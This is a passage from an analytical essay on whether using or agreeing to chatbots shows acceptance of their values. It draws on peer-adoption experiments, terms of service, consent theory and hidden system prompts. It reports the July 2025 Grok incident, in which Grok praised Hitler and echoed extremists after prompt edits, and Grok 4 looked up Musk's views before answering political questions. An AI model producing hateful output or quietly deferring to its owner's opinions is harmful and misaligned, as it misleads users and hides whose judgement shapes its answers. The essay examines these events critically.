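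Information about harm can reduce demand. The main experiment's margin of error does not rule out a fall of about $2.50 in parents' offers. In a follow-up, Bursztyn and colleagues added a summary of a policy report that warned of broader risks, and offers did drop. Even after reading this stronger warning, however, parents offered more when peer use was higher.

The evidence that parents reject the product is weaker than the evidence from the social media study, because parents could support a ban without giving anything up, whereas the students' choices might have cost them money. The working paper *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 458 of the 993 parents wanted no student to use AI but let their own teenager use it at least occasionally. Some of these parents, who make up 46% of the sample, do not seem to be caught in a trap. When asked why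 they allowed AI, 12.9% said they allowed it only outside schoolwork, which is consistent with wanting it out of school, and 11.1% said they did not control what their child used. Only 20.1%, or about one parent in eleven across the whole sample, mentioned their child falling behind. The researchers treat this as a lower bound because the answers were short and open-ended. The figures also leave out parents who were confused by the payment method, since half of those who tried the comprehension question about it failed.

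### Two families and one subscription

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting one way whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted that way. In an example with invented numbers, two families have children competing for the same university place. Each family that uses AI loses three points, for the subscription and the learning its child misses. If only one child has AI, that child gains four points by getting ahead and the other loses six by falling behind. If both have it, neither gets ahead.

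| | Family B buys | Family B doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Family A buys** | A: −3, B: −3 | A: +1, B: −6 |
| **Family A doesn't buy** | A: −6, B: +1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B buys, A gets −3 by buying and −6 by not buying. If B doesn't buy, A gets +1 by buying and 0 by not buying. A is better off buying in either case, and so is B, so both buy and each ends up with −3, when each would have had 0 if neither had bought. A gains one point by buying when B has no AI and three points when B has it, so demand rises with peer use, as it did in the experiment. An observer who saw the two purchases could correctly infer that each family preferred buying to being the only one without AI, but not that either was glad the product was on sale.

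Now suppose both families learn that the true cost is five points. If both buy, each gets −5, which is still better than the −6 from being the only family not to buy. They have more reason to want a ban, but they go on buying. If the other family doesn't buy, however, buying now gives −1 and not buying gives 0. A promise not to buy would therefore hold if the families trusted each other. With the original numbers it would fail even then, because either family could gain a point by breaking it.

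The parents' answers give mixed evidence about which version is more realistic. In a survey of 200 parents, most said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if no classmates did, which suggests that an agreement could hold. But in a separate replication of the payment experiment, parents who considered a state where only 20% of teenagers used AI still offered $17.98 on average. Many might therefore buy it even if most others did not. Similarly, the students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok after others had been asked to leave.

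In the example, raising the harm from three points to five lowers the value of buying from three points to one when the other person also buys. The real parents, however, barely lowered their offers. They may have given distant harm little weight when thinking about next term's grades, or they may have thought a paid plan would do little extra damage to a teenager who already used free AI.

### From unwanted products to unwanted values

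Both experiments concern whether a product should exist, so they fail the object test for AI values. A student can wish Instagram didn't exist without objecting to any of its rules, and a parent can want AI out of schools but still think Claude's refusals are sensible. Showing that other people's use can also keep someone using an AI whose values she dislikes would take a further argument.

In a survey of 500 Americans reported in the TikTok study, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. They had bought the phone but disagreed with Apple's release policy. The question was hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

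Bursztyn and colleagues also asked 202 parents about Khanmigo, a structured tutoring system, and Photomath, which solves maths problems. Willingness to pay rose at a similar rate for both as more peers used them, but 56% of parents supported banning AI maths solvers and only 39% supported banning the structured tutor. Whether an assistant gives the answer or makes the pupil work for it is an AI value, because it is a rule about what the system does and refuses to do. The parents' judgement therefore appears to depend on such rules, even when peer use affects their spending on both products in much the same way. The products also differ in price and in what they teach, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rule.

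Whether users can be trapped with a developer's values depends on the kind of network effect. Instagram is useless to someone whose friends are all elsewhere. Most chatbot users don't need to be on the same system as their friends, because a letter drafted with Claude reads the same to someone who uses ChatGPT. The pressure that keeps students on Instagram therefore applies only weakly to chatbots.

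Competition between peers is stronger, but it usually traps people into having some capable assistant while leaving them free to choose the developer. A pupil who needs AI to keep up can choose the developer whose description of a disputed border she finds fairest, provided the rival assistants are equally good at algebra. The exception is when an assistant's rules themselves affect who wins. The families' table also fits this case if "buys" means "uses an assistant that writes the whole essay" and "doesn't buy" means "uses one that only coaches". Both families choose the essay-writer, though both would prefer that every child had the coach. The same could happen to two salespeople if one assistant will exaggerate a product's merits and the other won't. In such cases competition favours permissive values, and the permissive developer's growing market share would look like approval of them.

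Researchers could test for this by adapting the TikTok design. They would ask students how much they would need to be paid to switch their own assistant to coaching only for a term, and then how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone on the course to switch. If most wanted money to switch alone but would pay for everyone to switch, they would be trapped with the permissive rule. Students who wanted money in both cases would like having their essays written.

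Widespread use could also make AI worse. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model people who work in pairs and can do their share themselves, leave it to AI, or do nothing. AI is cheaper than human effort, but its output gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on what earlier models wrote. In one of their examples, a finished product is worth 4.5 to each partner, human work costs 2 and AI work costs 1.5. Without AI, everyone works and gets 2.5. With AI whose quality falls steeply as use spreads, half the population ends up relying on it and everyone gets 2.25. This can happen even if nobody fears missing out. The result is mathematical and depends on developers failing to keep poor machine-written text out of their training data. It would leave people with worse AI, whichever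 developer's values they preferred.

Workplace standards can tie people to one developer. Suppose a team shares instructions and templates written for assistant A, but every member prefers B's values and would be better off if they all switched. Anyone who switches alone ends up worse off, because her files and methods no longer match her colleagues', so the team can stay on A indefinitely. Unlike the competing families, the team needs only a way to switch together, since once everyone is on B, nobody would gain by going back to A alone.

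Shared tools can have the same result outside a single firm. When teachers or programmers build add-ons for one company's model, each one makes that model more useful relative to its rivals, in addition to any difficulty of switching. People who use the model for its add-ons also get its values, including those unrelated to their work. A history teacher might stay with an assistant because all her department's lesson plans run on it, even though she thinks its account of a war is slanted.

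These effects occur together in schools. In a national survey of American school principals, Campos and Singleton (2026) found that AI use had spread rapidly while teacher training, guidance and policies lagged. Many families were therefore making the choice individually, as in the payoff table. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that schools adopt structured AI tools collectively, or that families agree to opt out together. A school that gave every pupil the same tutor could stop them competing to use the most permissive assistant, but they would then all be using a tutor with one developer's values, and that developer could count them all as users.

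## Clicking "I agree" to a chatbot's terms

Before a person, a firm or a school can use a chatbot, somebody has to accept the developer's terms. This is usually done through clickwrap, a contract that people accept by clicking a button or ticking a box, mostly without reading it. Clicking "I agree" expresses agreement more explicitly than using an app every day does, but it can be evidence of approval only for what the contract contains, and the contracts for the best-known chatbots contain very little about AI values.

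### What is in the contract

Most of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) concerns data, money and liability. ChatGPT users take responsibility for what they type and what ChatGPT produces, and they agree to check answers before relying on them. OpenAI may train its models on their conversations unless they opt out. Most disputes go to a private arbitrator, users give up the right to join a class action, and the terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is more. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get a separate version.

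Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover Claude, deal with much the same subjects, but disputes go to the courts in San Francisco. Anthropic prints the limits on its liability in capitals, "to make sure that you see it". The third contract is for Grok, now provided by SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) require most users to sue in one of two Texas counties and bring any federal claim within a year.

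| | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as agreeing | Using the service | Accessing the service | Accepting the terms, or accessing, interacting with or using the service |
| Notice of new terms | 30 days if the change materially harms users, otherwise only posting | Posting or some other notice | A new date at the top of the page |
| How to refuse new terms | Stop using it | Stop using it | Stop using it |
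| Rules for the model's own behaviour | None | None | None, only a warning that some settings and prompts may produce coarse, sexual or violent output |

OpenAI's Terms of Use don't mention its *Model Spec* (2025), a separate public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls it "our formal framework for model behavior". One of the *Model Spec*'s stated goals is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. On the web page with Anthropic's consumer terms, the only link to Claude's constitution is in the footer, in a different column from the legal documents.

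OpenAI's contract requires users to follow its usage policies, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) linked to the announcement of the Model Spec, so a determined reader could find the Model Spec by starting from the contract. But a link to background reading doesn't make the Model Spec part of the agreement. The reader would also need to read OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which are part of the agreement and override the main terms where the two conflict.

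The contracts protect the models' rules without setting them out. ChatGPT users promise not to bypass OpenAI's safety measures, and Claude users make a similar promise to Anthropic. A novelist who tricks ChatGPT into writing a scene it had refused may therefore have broken her contract, even though the contract doesn't describe which scenes ChatGPT refuses. All three companies also have users acknowledge that some output will not reflect the company's views, so it is odd to treat the click as an endorsement of how the chatbot answers.

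Users can learn something about AI values from the rules developers set for users' conduct. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using its services for weapons development, political campaigning or academic dishonesty, so users can guess that ChatGPT will refuse some such requests. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, sorted the restrictions that five developers placed on users in November 2025 into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in ten, DeepSeek in eight and xAI, which then ran Grok, in seven. For instance, Anthropic had a rule against sexually explicit content, and xAI did not.

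These rules are still a poor guide to how a model behaves. None of the 15 categories covers how a chatbot should describe a disputed border or whether it should flatter people. The rules may also mislead readers. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms rule out diagnosis and treatment as intended uses. Yet in January 2026, the company launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

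### Agreeing to whatever comes next

A user who tests a chatbot for a week, likes its rules and then clicks "I agree" is also agreeing to later versions that she has not seen. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to modify Claude "at any time without notice", so it can change what Claude refuses.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined the terms for six chatbots offered to European consumers in November 2025. All six companies promised 30 days' notice before changing the terms, but all six could change the service itself without notice. That includes replacing the underlying model, and with it the values the user had tested.

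The other party to the contract can change too. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 2 January 2025, and new versions followed on 14 February, 7 April and 9 June. Grok's users were still contracting with xAI under the April 2026 version, but by late October they were contracting with SpaceXSI. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI reserve the right to transfer the contract to another company, while users may not transfer it to anyone. If clicking "I agree" did authorise a company to set AI values, users might not know a year later which company held that authority.

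### Why the law does not require reading

American courts generally ask whether a company gave reasonably clear notice of its terms, and whether the person then did something that plainly showed agreement. Two decisions of the federal appeals court in New York show what does and doesn't meet this test. Both applied California law, which also governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software by clicking a "Download" button. The only mention of a licence was further down the page, where they would not see it unless they scrolled. The court held that they had not agreed to the licence, because a reasonable person would not have known it was there. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), a sentence below the "Register" button said that anyone creating an account agreed to the terms of service, with a link to them. Spencer Meyer said he had not noticed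 the link or read the terms. The court held that he had agreed to them anyway, because the screen was uncluttered and a reasonable smartphone user would have understood that registering meant accepting the terms.

Under contract law, whether a person has agreed depends mostly on how her conduct looks to the other side. This makes contracts dependable, because otherwise anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming not to have read it. A court can therefore find that a user agreed to a chatbot's terms even if it learns nothing about her opinion of them.

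Treating mere use as agreement is more doubtful, because users would have to read the terms to find out that use counts. Under an archived Irish edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, people who have not agreed to the terms become bound "by using the Services". SpaceXSI claims full rights to train on whatever people type into Grok without logging in. After *Specht*, a court might well refuse to enforce such clauses against someone who saw no notice of them. Posting new terms may not bind users either. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that a telephone customer was not bound by changes the company had put on its website without telling him.

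European law gives more protection to people who don't read the terms. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that chatbot terms may fail this test because they make users solely liable for output that the company's model produces, without any guidance on how to control it. This is a legal argument, not a ruling, but the directive is based on the assumption that a signature doesn't prove a contract is fair.

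### How few people read

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did spent too little time to read more than a small part. Browsing records would miss anyone who first read the licence while installing the program, but almost nobody compared licences before choosing what to buy.

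In *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students at an American university sign up for NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. Its terms of service would have taken about 16 minutes to read at normal speed, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and another allowed NameDrop to share their data with their employers and the National Security Agency. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

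Students in a university study may be more trusting than they would be elsewhere. But that doesn't easily explain the result, since presumably none of them thought a website should be able to take their child. Clicking "I agree" is not evidence of acceptance when 93% of people do it for terms they would reject.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result. If nobody can use a chatbot without clicking "I agree", then users who accept its values and users who detest them have all clicked. The probability of clicking is 100% in both groups, so the ratio is one. The company therefore learns nothing about a user's opinion from her click that it could not already infer from her use of the product.

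Reading the terms carefully might not help users much. Pandit and colleagues had two people read each chatbot's terms and answer 59 questions about them. In 86 cases, one reader found something the other hadn't, or their answers differed, and a colleague familiar with legal terms had to help settle the matter. The researchers also had trouble finding the right documents. Microsoft's link to the terms for its Copilot chatbot led to a marketing page.

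### Whether clicking or staying is consent

As Beetham's view of contracts implies, clicking "I agree" could give a developer a right without proving anything about people's opinions. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons separates consent, the deliberate act of giving someone else a right, from approval, an attitude. A tenant who signs a lease she thinks is outrageous still gives the landlord the right to enter and repair the boiler.

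The idea that use implies agreement has a long history in political philosophy. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory gives "tacit consent" to its laws, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway. In his view, people who have done no more than this are bound only as long as they enjoy the territory, and they can end the obligation by leaving. OpenAI's terms work the same way, in that using ChatGPT counts as agreeing to them and anyone who dislikes a change must stop using it.

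David Hume replied in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. He wrote that one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume added that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice.

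Leaving a chatbot is usually much easier than leaving a country or a ship. Hume's comparison to a man carried aboard a ship asleep is therefore a poor fit for someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes and can stop tonight. It fits an employee who must use her firm's assistant to keep her job better. Hume also argued that people give implied consent only when they think the matter depends on their choice, which applies to both users. Most people who click past a sign-up screen don't think they are deciding who should set an AI system's rules.

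Simmons worked out when silence can count as consent. His example is a chairman who announces that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have consented, provided five conditions hold:

- They know that the situation calls for consent.
- They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it.
- It is clear when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
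- Objecting does not cost them dearly.

OpenAI's arbitration clause comes close to meeting these conditions. New users can opt out by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account, and nothing in the terms stops those who do from using ChatGPT. The clause falls short mainly because many users don't know it exists. The rules for ChatGPT's own behaviour fall much further short. The terms set no period for objecting to them, and users can object only by leaving, which is easy for some people and very hard for others.

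All three companies already let account holders refuse the use of their conversations for training without rejecting the other terms, though Anthropic still trains on conversations that users rate or that its safety systems flag. A developer could handle some AI values in the same way, for instance by asking new users whether they want the chatbot to give its own view on political questions. Users who said yes would then be consenting to a particular rule that they could have refused while keeping the product. Their consent would not cover rules that the developer refuses to make optional, such as a ban on helping to build weapons.

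Stone and Mittelstadt apply the consent argument to automated decision systems. They require consent to be informed, meaning the person knows enough to reach a considered decision, and voluntary, meaning she has reasonable alternatives.

The systems they study often fail the first requirement because companies keep the workings secret, or because people don't know that anyone is using such a system on them. Publishing more would help only partly, since some models are too complex for most people to understand even with an explanation. To be properly informed, people might also need to know what data the developer used and how the system is likely to affect them.

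A system can fail the second requirement in three ways. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk score on a defendant. Every provider in a sector may use automated systems. Or some providers may not use them, but be too far away or otherwise out of reach. Poor and marginalised people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so a company that relied on consent would have the weakest claim over the people with the most to lose. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-stakes systems, because people can reasonably be expected to do without those.

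Casual chatbot use meets these requirements better than a bail algorithm does. The user knows she is talking to a machine, can see its answers and can go elsewhere. She can also judge a rule such as "don't give legal advice" without understanding how the model works. But she doesn't know what the rules are. Developers could fix much of that by publishing them and showing them to people at sign-up. This would still not give a choice to a patient whose only local clinic uses the chatbot to decide who sees a doctor.

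### The case for unread contracts

One can reasonably argue that it doesn't matter whether users read the terms. People validly sign leases, insurance policies and loan agreements they have not read, and daily life would be unworkable if they couldn't. *Demo* (2025), which presents a tool for answering questions about terms of service, cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every policy they encountered online would take Americans 201 hours a year. Skipping them is therefore a sensible decision about how to spend one's time.

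The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave the best-known account of what such a person agrees to. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that she gives specific assent to the few terms she bargained over, such as the price, and blanket assent to the rest, as long as the unread terms are not unreasonable and don't defeat the purpose of the deal. On this account, NameDrop's students agreed to join a social network on ordinary terms, but not to give up a child.

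Blanket assent could cover many of a chatbot's refusals. A new user presumably expects the developer to have some rules and would not be shocked that the chatbot won't help build a bomb. But Llewellyn's account depends on a shared sense of what is normal. Tenants know roughly what leases contain because leases have been around for centuries, but people have much less idea of what is normal for a chatbot. On political questions, there may be no answer that everyone would call reasonable. Llewellyn's account therefore supports the rules that few people would have challenged anyway.

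In another defence, economists argue that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. A seller usually can't tell who reads the terms, so it must offer everybody terms good enough to keep the readers. Suppose a company makes $10 from each of 1,000 customers and could make another 50 cents from each by adding a harsh clause. If 48 customers read the clause and left, the company would make $9,996 instead of $10,000, so it would leave the clause out. If only two left, it would make $10,479, so it would add the clause. Bakos and colleagues found about two readers per thousand at most, and concluded that this was too few to restrain sellers in this way.

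Chatbot terms are consistent with weak market discipline. Pandit and colleagues compared six services and found that all six had the same position on matters such as accuracy, performance and notice of changes. None guaranteed accuracy, for example. That may be because customers don't compare terms, or because nobody can yet guarantee that a chatbot is accurate. The terms were not identical, however, as only DeepSeek let users train their own models on its output.

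Careful customers may have more influence over AI values than over arbitration clauses. A user can notice a refusal without reading the terms, and a journalist who publishes a chatbot's slanted answer informs thousands of people at once. But this pressure comes from what people see the chatbot do, so it doesn't make clicking "I agree" stronger evidence that users accept the chatbot's values. Customers may also want different things. Anyone who reads a harsh liability clause wants it gone, while some who notice a chatbot's refusals want fewer of them and others want more.

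### Agreeing on behalf of other people

Even a perfectly informed and voluntary click would be an agreement only between the user and the developer. It could settle what the developer may do with the user's data, what she must pay and perhaps which rules her own assistant follows. People can agree to be bound by someone else's judgement, as when they join a club whose committee can change the rules, but they can't agree to this on their neighbours' behalf.

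Suppose a manager at a bank accepts the terms for an assistant that 200 colleagues will use and that will answer questions from 50,000 customers. Only the manager has agreed to the terms, but the other 50,200 people will also have to deal with the assistant's rules on what to refuse and favour. They may be happy with those rules, but the manager's click isn't evidence that they are.

Under SpaceXSI's terms, users who upload someone's image or voice promise that they have obtained all the permissions SpaceXSI needs to use it. If the promise is false, the company may have a claim against the user, but the person whose image or voice was uploaded still hasn't consented. A user's agreement to the terms therefore doesn't settle complaints about Grok's rules from people who never agreed to them.

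A developer might reply that it doesn't need anyone's consent to set its chatbot's values. A newspaper editor decides what to print without asking the town, and people who dislike her politics can buy another paper. Stone and Mittelstadt allow for this reply by assuming that a company needs no new authorisation for powers it already holds legitimately, such as hiring and firing within the law. They ask for authorisation only where an automated system creates a new power or gives an existing one to someone new.

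If setting a chatbot's values is like editing a newspaper, the developer had the right to do it before anyone accepted the terms. The comparison is less convincing when a government department or an employer uses the chatbot to deal with people who can't go elsewhere. The developer then influences decisions that officials and managers used to make, and the people affected are usually not the ones who accepted the terms.

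## Hidden system prompts and what users know

Many of a chatbot's rules are in its system prompt, and few are in its contract. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from a developer or deployer that take priority over the user's requests. If it forbids copyrighted material, the chatbot should refuse a request for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach. This example comes from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), which reports that most companies keep their prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them.

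In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then, unusually, published the prompt. Grok's users were therefore better placed than most chatbot users to find out why it started praising Hitler two months later.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On Friday 4 July, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the company had "significantly" improved Grok. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI added instructions to the system prompt that weekend. The instructions were to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

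Before the edit, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR notes is true. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". The technology news site The Decoder reports that when the New York Times tested Grok after the edit, Grok linked the left with more violent incidents. Someone who asked before and after that weekend could have got opposite answers, with only Musk's vague announcement as a warning.

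On Tuesday 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", recommended Hitler as the man to deal with Jewish people, and wrote violent rape narratives when users asked for them. Turkey blocked some access to Grok. By that afternoon, Grok had stopped posting text replies.

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code change had brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran experiments to find out which lines had done the damage, and blamed three. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In a thread full of hatred, matching the tone meant adding to the hatred.

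The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. A user who read the public file on the morning of 8 July would therefore have missed an instruction that xAI later blamed, though they would have found one about political incorrectness that it did not. The explanation also comes from xAI itself, and outsiders can't easily check it because the line is missing from the public file.

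| July 2025 | What xAI did | What a careful reader of the public prompts could know |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Told Grok to distrust the media and not to avoid politically incorrect claims | Both instructions |
| 7–8 | Brought back old instructions by mistake | Nothing about the line on offending people |
| 8–9 | Deleted the "politically incorrect" instruction | The deletion, but not the cause xAI later gave |
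| 11–12 | Apologised, and gave Grok permission to be politically incorrect in new words | The new permission, three days after the deletion |
| 15 | Told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok | The new instruction |

The last edit dealt with a problem in xAI's next model, Grok 4. When someone asked it about American immigration policy, its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's views. As The Decoder points out, the published prompt did not tell it to do this, and instead told it to look for sources representing all sides. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what its maker or its maker's owner had said. If that is right, Grok 4 was deferring to Musk on political questions although nobody at xAI had told it to, and users could hardly have accepted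 a priority that the developer had not chosen.

### Where a chatbot's rules come from

System prompts are only one of several layers of rules. The deepest is training, in which a developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and then rewards some kinds of answer over others. Training leaves the model with tendencies that are hard to change afterwards. On 12 July, Musk complained in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. In the New York Times tests, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, but its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

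Some developers also publish a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution, that guides training but doesn't guarantee the result. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) wrote test questions for each statement in three such documents and had each developer's own model judge whether its answers complied. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%, though Google's document was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. Some of the failures were the judges' mistakes. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's document asked for only generic advice in an emergency. Newer models may do better or worse, but a user who has read the whole specification still knows only how the developer wants the chatbot to behave and can't be sure that it will.

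The system prompt comes on top of training, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. Neumann and colleagues give the example of Claude, whose prompt at one time allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes as long as it did not directly promote harm. Within months, a new version ruled out graphic sexual or violent creative writing. If a crime novelist had read and approved of the first version, that approval would soon have applied to a rule no longer in force.

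A business that builds a product on a developer's model can add its own instructions. A bank, for example, might tell its assistant to discuss only the bank's own accounts. The developer's basic rules still apply, so the bank can narrow or adjust what the model does but can't remove every limit. Users may be able to add preferences, such as a friendlier tone, but these rank below everything else. The customer sees the assistant's answers but not the bank's instructions. If the assistant won't compare the bank's mortgage with a rival's, she can't tell whether the bank, the developer or an accident of training is responsible.

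### What developers publish

The public can read some of the texts that shape a model's behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, but not others. Ahmed and colleagues, who tested models from six developers in 2025, identified only those two documents and Google's Sparrow rules as behaviour specifications.

For system prompts, the positions of OpenAI and xAI are almost reversed. When Neumann and colleagues collected prompts in July 2025, they took Claude's and Grok's from official sources but relied on public collections of extracted prompts for ChatGPT's. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, wrote that same month that the developers of most big models did not share their prompts. xAI still listed its prompt repository in October 2025, but a public file is only useful if it matches the prompt the chatbot is running. Willison noted that xAI was updating its file by hand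 and urged it to publish new prompts automatically. Deployers' instructions reach the public mostly by accident or through the press, as happened with two prompts used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Developers can have legitimate reasons to keep system prompts secret, since a published prompt can help people get around safety rules or help rivals copy a product. These reasons mainly justify withholding details. A developer can publish the principle that its model refuses to help with weapons while withholding the list of phrases that trigger the refusal, much as a tax office can publish the tax code while keeping its audit triggers secret. The security reason for hiding an instruction to distrust newspapers is much less clear.

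More generally, AI developers have become less open. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, scores companies on 100 indicators of openness about matters such as training data and how their models are used. In December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. OpenAI lost 14 points. The researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy, which probably explains part of the fall. But companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. xAI tied for last place with 14 points, even though it published Grok's prompts. Users therefore can't tell from a company's score whether it discloses its AI values.

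### What users know and want

Neumann and colleagues set out to learn what system prompts contain and what users think of them. They gathered 1,309 prompts, of which 1,107 were for chatbots with a single purpose, such as teaching beginners German. They first coded 41 prompts by hand, most of them official, then used a language model to help them find themes in the whole set. Seven topics emerged:

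- the AI's role and identity
- its capabilities
- its style of communication
- safety and legal compliance
- technical operation
- values and principles
- the quality of answers

AI values come up under several of these headings. In July, xAI blamed seemingly stylistic instructions, such as one to be "engaging", for leading Grok to echo extremists.

The researchers then surveyed 109 English-speaking users. 43% knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected it, and 12% had no idea. These figures probably overstate awareness among the general public, because nearly half of the respondents used AI at least daily and "I suspected as much" is an easy answer to give in a survey. The question also covered only whether such instructions exist, and someone who knows that Grok has a system prompt may not know what it contains.

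A user can also know something about a chatbot's values without knowing how the developer put them there. Someone who has never heard of system prompts may know from Musk's posts that he wants Grok to be less politically correct, and may like that. So 43% is not an upper limit on the share of these users who could accept their chatbot's values. The survey asked only about system prompts, so it doesn't show how many people have heard of OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution.

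Most respondents (89%) wanted some transparency about system prompts, including 21% who wanted it only in certain situations, such as medical or legal advice, but 73% also agreed that publishing prompts could create security risks. Respondents most often wanted to see the information on first use, after an update, and whenever they opened the settings. When asked what form it should take, they chose the complete prompt in 27% of cases and a summary in 23%.

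They also wanted influence, though few wanted to write the rules themselves:

| Preferred influence over system prompts | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Setting preferences | 20% |
| Choosing between ready-made options | 15% |
| Automatic adaptation to the user | 14% |
| Unrestricted editing | 8% |
| No influence | 13% |

Altogether, 79% wanted some form of control. One participant who preferred limits worried about people using full control to get instructions for improvised weapons.

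A user may ask to see a system prompt because she suspects a political agenda or because she is curious, so her request doesn't show whether she accepts the rules in it. When respondents divided 100 points among possible risks of system prompts, biased worldviews received the most, an average of 16.4. This is some evidence that they care about AI values when asked about them. It is weaker evidence that they would read the rules, since people routinely skip the terms they agree to. Neumann and colleagues asked only what people would like. They suggest giving users a short guide to a prompt's priorities and making the full text available in the settings.

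### How much a person has to know

Requiring users to know every rule would be unreasonable. The nine official Claude prompts in the study averaged almost 12,000 characters, or around 2,000 words, and they cover only one layer of the rules. Reading the prompts would also not be enough to understand their effects. xAI's engineers had the complete text of Grok's instructions and still needed experiments to work out which lines had caused the trouble. If acceptance required understanding what each line does, even those engineers could not have accepted Grok's values on 8 July.

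At the other extreme, users might need to know only that a company sets the rules and where to find them. A user who knows that xAI writes Grok's instructions, and is content to leave that to xAI, trusts the company but has not judged Grok's values. That trust also depends on being able to check the instructions, and in July 2025 the published version was missing an important line.

Knowing the main principles is a more sensible standard, but someone has to decide which principles are the main ones. If the developer decides, it can list honesty and helpfulness and leave out anything awkward. A better test is whether learning the remaining rules would change the user's mind. Suppose a man likes Grok because he has heard that it is irreverent and sceptical of the press. If he then reads the instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, he probably won't mind, because he expected it.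 If he finds out that Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering his question about immigration, he may change his mind. He would then have known enough to accept Grok's attitude to the press but not its handling of politics.

On this test, how much users need to know depends on how surprising the rules are. As with Llewellyn's blanket assent, people need no notice of rules they would expect anyway. But an instruction to favour certain sources on a disputed question, or to steer people towards the developer's own products, needs to be somewhere users will see it. Researchers can apply the test by asking people for their opinion of a chatbot, showing them its rules and asking again. If few change their minds, the rough idea of the rules they started with was good enough.

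Users' knowledge also goes out of date, because developers can change the rules after users have judged them. Users don't need to hear about every change of wording, but a company that wants to cite their acceptance has to tell them when it changes something they would care about.

### Ignorance of the law

One objection is that hardly anyone has read laws such as the tax code or the building regulations, yet those laws still bind them. It seems unfair to demand that chatbot users know more about a developer's rules than voters know about their country's laws.

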